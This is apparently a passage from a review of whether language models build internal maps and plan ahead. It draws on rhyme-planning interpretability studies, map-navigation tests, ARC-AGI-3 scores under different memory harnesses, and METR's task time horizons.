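Rhyming couplets are a simple test of look-ahead because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and fit the words before it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model without reasoning training. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model would write word by word without much forethought.

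The researchers found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the second line began. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to occur with a particular concept. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it". When they left that feature intact but suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". These interventions show that the early activity influenced a word several places later.

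Three studies from 2026 looked for the same ability in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between decoding and intervention at the line break. A vector there is "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from vectors at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it with a vector from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output toward that rhyme.

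Models of similar size can differ on the stricter test. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the vector at the line break could redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) but not in Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Both models had a feature for words that rhyme with "night". In Gemma, it was also active at the end of the first line, where a rhyme was due, but not at the end of the second. In Llama, it was not specifically active at the line break. Llama can still rhyme, so it may select the word later.

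*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen3 models and found that inserting a rhyme changed the final word in the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It also changed some of the words leading up to the rhyme, which could mean that the models prepare for the word they have chosen. But the preparation seems weak. Given the altered beginning of the line without the inserted rhyme, a model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. With the new rhyme inserted, the model was as likely to produce that rhyme after the original beginning as after the altered one.

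### Which maps and what kind of planning

The word "map" covers representations that differ in origin and in how the network uses them. The table lists those with good evidence from interventions, and the main limit of each.

| Ability | Networks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking position in one familiar world | Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network | The network learned that world from millions of examples |
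| Building coordinates for a new grid | The Foraging Model | It did not choose routes to a goal |
| Storing stated links and combining them on demand | Open language models from roughly 10 billion parameters | Three entities and two links |
| Selecting a later word in advance | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and larger Qwen3 models | One line of verse |

These findings are enough to reject the claim that nothing in a language model functions as a cognitive map. Transformers can learn such maps by predicting text or moves, without a built-in hippocampal module. The results from taxi rides and grids also suggest a possible cause, other than the architecture, for failures on new layouts. Training on good solutions may teach a network to produce them without teaching it the layout.

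The evidence for planning is weaker. Selecting a rhyme gives a model a target, but none of these studies shows a model comparing several possible lines by where they would lead. The taxi network came closest to using a map to reach a goal. Its compass favoured moves in the right direction, which works on most of Manhattan's streets but would fail in a maze where the only route to the exit starts by leading away from it. To plan in the full sense, a network would have to represent the results of moves it had not yet made and choose between them.

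None of these studies measured a reasoning model while it was writing out its reasoning. Qin and colleagues point out that each token of a chain of thought adds to the stored keys and values that later tokens can use. A model that writes "so Beth is Carol's mother" changes its map while answering, and an experiment that freezes the map before the question cannot capture this change.

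## Exploration and long tasks in unfamiliar environments

A puzzle prompt that states every connection and rule gives a model information that Tolman's rats had to learn by exploring the maze. In an interactive test, the model has to discover how its environment works by acting in it, remember what it finds over many steps, and use that information to reach a goal. This is closer to Tolman's experiments, but failures are harder to explain, because the model may never have tried the action that reveals a rule, or may have found the rule and failed to retain it.

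### Maps without free exploration

*GameTraversalBenchmark* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024), an early map test, did not require exploration. It gave language models 150 game maps written as grids of letters. Each model was given the whole map, its own position and a target square, and had to write out all the moves to the target at once. The score rewarded short routes and gave partial credit for stopping near the target. GPT-4-Turbo scored 44.97 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 67.84 per cent in a preliminary test. All but the top four models in the main comparison did worse than a program that was given only the distance to the target and made that many random moves. Most models of 2024 evidently had trouble following a route even when given the whole map.

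In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned small areas of 15 cities into grids of 20 by 20 squares, with roads, junctions and 9 to 21 landmarks. An agent exploring a grid saw only the five-by-five area around it. Once it had visited every landmark, it answered multiple-choice questions about directions, distances, nearby landmarks, dense areas and the shortest of several routes.

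A fixed rule, rather than the model, picked the next landmark (the nearest one, a random visible one or the next on a list), and a program computed the shortest road to it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the exploration strategy had little effect on accuracy. This holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose overall score varied by less than a point, but Claude 4.5's varied by nearly nine points. Every rule also led the agent to all the landmarks, so the study did not include a really poor explorer.

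The format of the agent's memory mattered more. The table shows the percentage of the 60 route questions that each model answered correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

| Memory | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 | Qwen-3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 50 | 62 | 58 | 73 | 23 |
| List of places and routes, in order of travel | 92 | 92 | 95 | 85 | 58 |
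| Graph of connections | 92 | 95 | 92 | 80 | 88 |
| Two-dimensional map | 93 | 93 | 92 | 82 | 88 |

The conversation already contained the agent's observations, so the lower scores in the first row reflect difficulty in using available information. Organising the record in advance removed much of that difficulty. In one case, asking the model to think step by step did too, raising DeepSeek's score with the list from 58 to 88 per cent.

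Across all five kinds of question, the list was the best single format for every model, ahead of the graph and the map. GPT-5.2 got 82 per cent of the distance questions right with the list but only 45 per cent with the map. However, the list included the exact routes the agent had travelled, which the program had chosen because they were the shortest, so a model could have looked up some of the answers. The graph scores are better evidence that the models could use a map, although the models only had to pick the shortest of the routes offered, not find one themselves.

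### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released a test made up of games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as turn-based and played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five key actions and an undo action, and may also be able to select a cell. Players must explore to find out what the actions do and how to win. In the prompt, a language model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", to limit the use of prior knowledge.

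The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. According to *Schema* (2026), this tests whether an agent can turn its discoveries into efficient plans. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 other games, known as the semi-private set, and reserves 55 more for a competition. The hidden games are harder and largely use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less.

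The paper lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. An earlier list in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also included memory, which later turned out to have a large effect on scores.

### Comparing a model's actions with people's

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When it reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

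For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent completes the level in a actions, its score is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

An agent that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so a model can simulate any number of moves in its reasoning without lowering its score.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with n levels, the score is

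E = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

where an unfinished level counts as zero. A cap prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. Suppose a game has five levels and an agent completes the first three as efficiently as people do. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it needs twice as many actions on each of those levels, its score falls to 10 per cent. The foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

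### Scores from March to September 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result at the March release, 0.50 per cent as rescored in April. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. Because of the squaring, an agent can make some progress and still score this low. For example, it would get 0.50 per cent if it completed only the first of five levels in every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as people needed. But an agent with that score could not have completed many of the later levels.

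On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness gives models from all companies the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep.

An agent that completed every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would also score about 63 per cent, so the figure alone does not show where Astra lost points. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics, although it had expected them to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra therefore probably lost most of those points on levels it did not complete.

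These may no longer be the highest scores. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but a limited search found no ARC-AGI-3 result for it.

### The effect of keeping earlier reasoning

With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games. OpenAI had reported a similar, smaller effect in July after investigating why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. The official harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Since one frame has 4,096 cells, this limit leaves room for about 40 frames.

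OpenAI changed both settings, retaining the model's reasoning between actions and using compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in this result and ran the test itself, but ARC Prize later found a larger difference with Astra. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning level.

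| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

On the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although Astra did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its earlier thinking has to work out the game again every turn, which takes a lot of reasoning, while one that keeps its conclusions can act on them immediately.

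This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the score also rose by more than 60 points in the row for no reasoning, where there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Compacting the history may account for much of that gain. ARC Prize did not report the effects of the two features separately, and outsiders cannot read the reasoning state that the harness preserves.

Astra had the same weights in both conditions, so its failures on the Standard harness do not show that it was unable to discover the rules or plan with them. The same caution applies to the one-move version of the 8-puzzle, because each call started without the earlier plan.

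Some supporters of the argument from the brain could see this as evidence for their view, since a memory outside the network made up for a weakness of the model. But the Provider Adapter does not supply a map, a search procedure or the rules of the game. The model chose every action here, whereas in the Modular Agentic Planner a program decided how to search. Retaining the reasoning restores text that the model wrote and the Standard harness removed, so it adds no new component to the network. Compaction is more of an addition, because something has to decide which parts of the history to keep.

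How much credit Astra deserves depends on whether the planner is the model alone or the model in its harness. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a system that preserves its work. Its 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness is better for comparing models, because all of them use that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

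Some of the help a harness gives can be specific to the test. In one variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. In another game, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but excludes harnesses designed for the benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's best scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". However, the differences ARC Prize describes concern memory, not the wording of the prompt.

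### Time horizons

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes. Evidence about longer work comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent may have to find its way around unfamiliar files, run programs and pursue one goal over many steps.

METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and records how often a model succeeds. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times out of five. METR fits a curve that can be written as

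P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where P is the probability of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50 per cent horizon and β the steepness of the decline. If β were 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 50 per cent horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, because METR needs enough tasks on both sides of the point where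 success falls to one half and has few that take people so long. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

The growth from minutes to hours makes it hard to argue that language models cannot sustain goal-directed work at all. But human working time is a poor measure of how far ahead a model has to plan. A task that takes a person 12 hours may consist of many familiar steps, and a model that knows a programming library well can skip hours of reading. Horizons can also lengthen because a model makes fewer errors per step, as in the addition experiments, or because it gets better at noticing and fixing failed programs.

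### Several abilities in one score

The tests in this section leave different parts of the work to the model.

| Test | Who explores | Record of the environment | Who chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maps used by Nasir and colleagues | Nobody | Complete map in the prompt | The model |
| City maps used by Wei and colleagues | An agent following fixed rules | Conversation, list, graph or map | A program during exploration; the model then answers questions |
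| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | The model | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | The model | Preserved reasoning and a compacted history | The model |
| METR's tasks | The model | Files and the history of the work | The model, with tools |

Planning is only one of the abilities these tasks require. Prior knowledge can replace exploration, especially in software tasks. ARC-AGI-3 limits this advantage, but its designers suspect that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on the two earlier versions of the test. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 used ARC's standard colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are more distinctive, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what Astra practised on.

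An agent with a poor plan can also succeed by recovering from errors, since a game that allows undoing or restarting lets it try many things until it finds a solution. The program that won a preview competition in 2025 learned to predict which actions would change the picture and explored those first. It used no language model and, according to ARC Prize, hoped to find a winning combination by chance. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. Scoring by action count penalises this approach, so Astra's result is much harder to explain by trial and error. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The comparison with people is less decisive, because the testers earned a bonus for each game they solved and nothing for saving actions.

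Tools can take over the planning itself. ARC Prize describes another experiment in which Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' patrols and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra had to understand the game to choose and write these programs, but ordinary software then did the searching.

The notes Astra wrote while using the Standard harness are closer to direct evidence of a map. They recorded the positions of objects, the rules Astra had inferred and the order of the moves it intended to make. One note listed, in order, three adjustments to two mechanisms. If such notes guide Astra's actions, they work as a written model of the environment. But ARC Prize chose the examples, and it did not alter a note to see whether Astra's next move would change to match.

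Even a near-perfect score therefore does not show that a model has a cognitive map. A better test would add a revaluation to a game the model has already learned and check whether its first moves from the start suit the change. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this when later levels recombine familiar mechanics, but its score does not separate the actions a model uses to learn a new mechanic from those it uses to carry out a plan.
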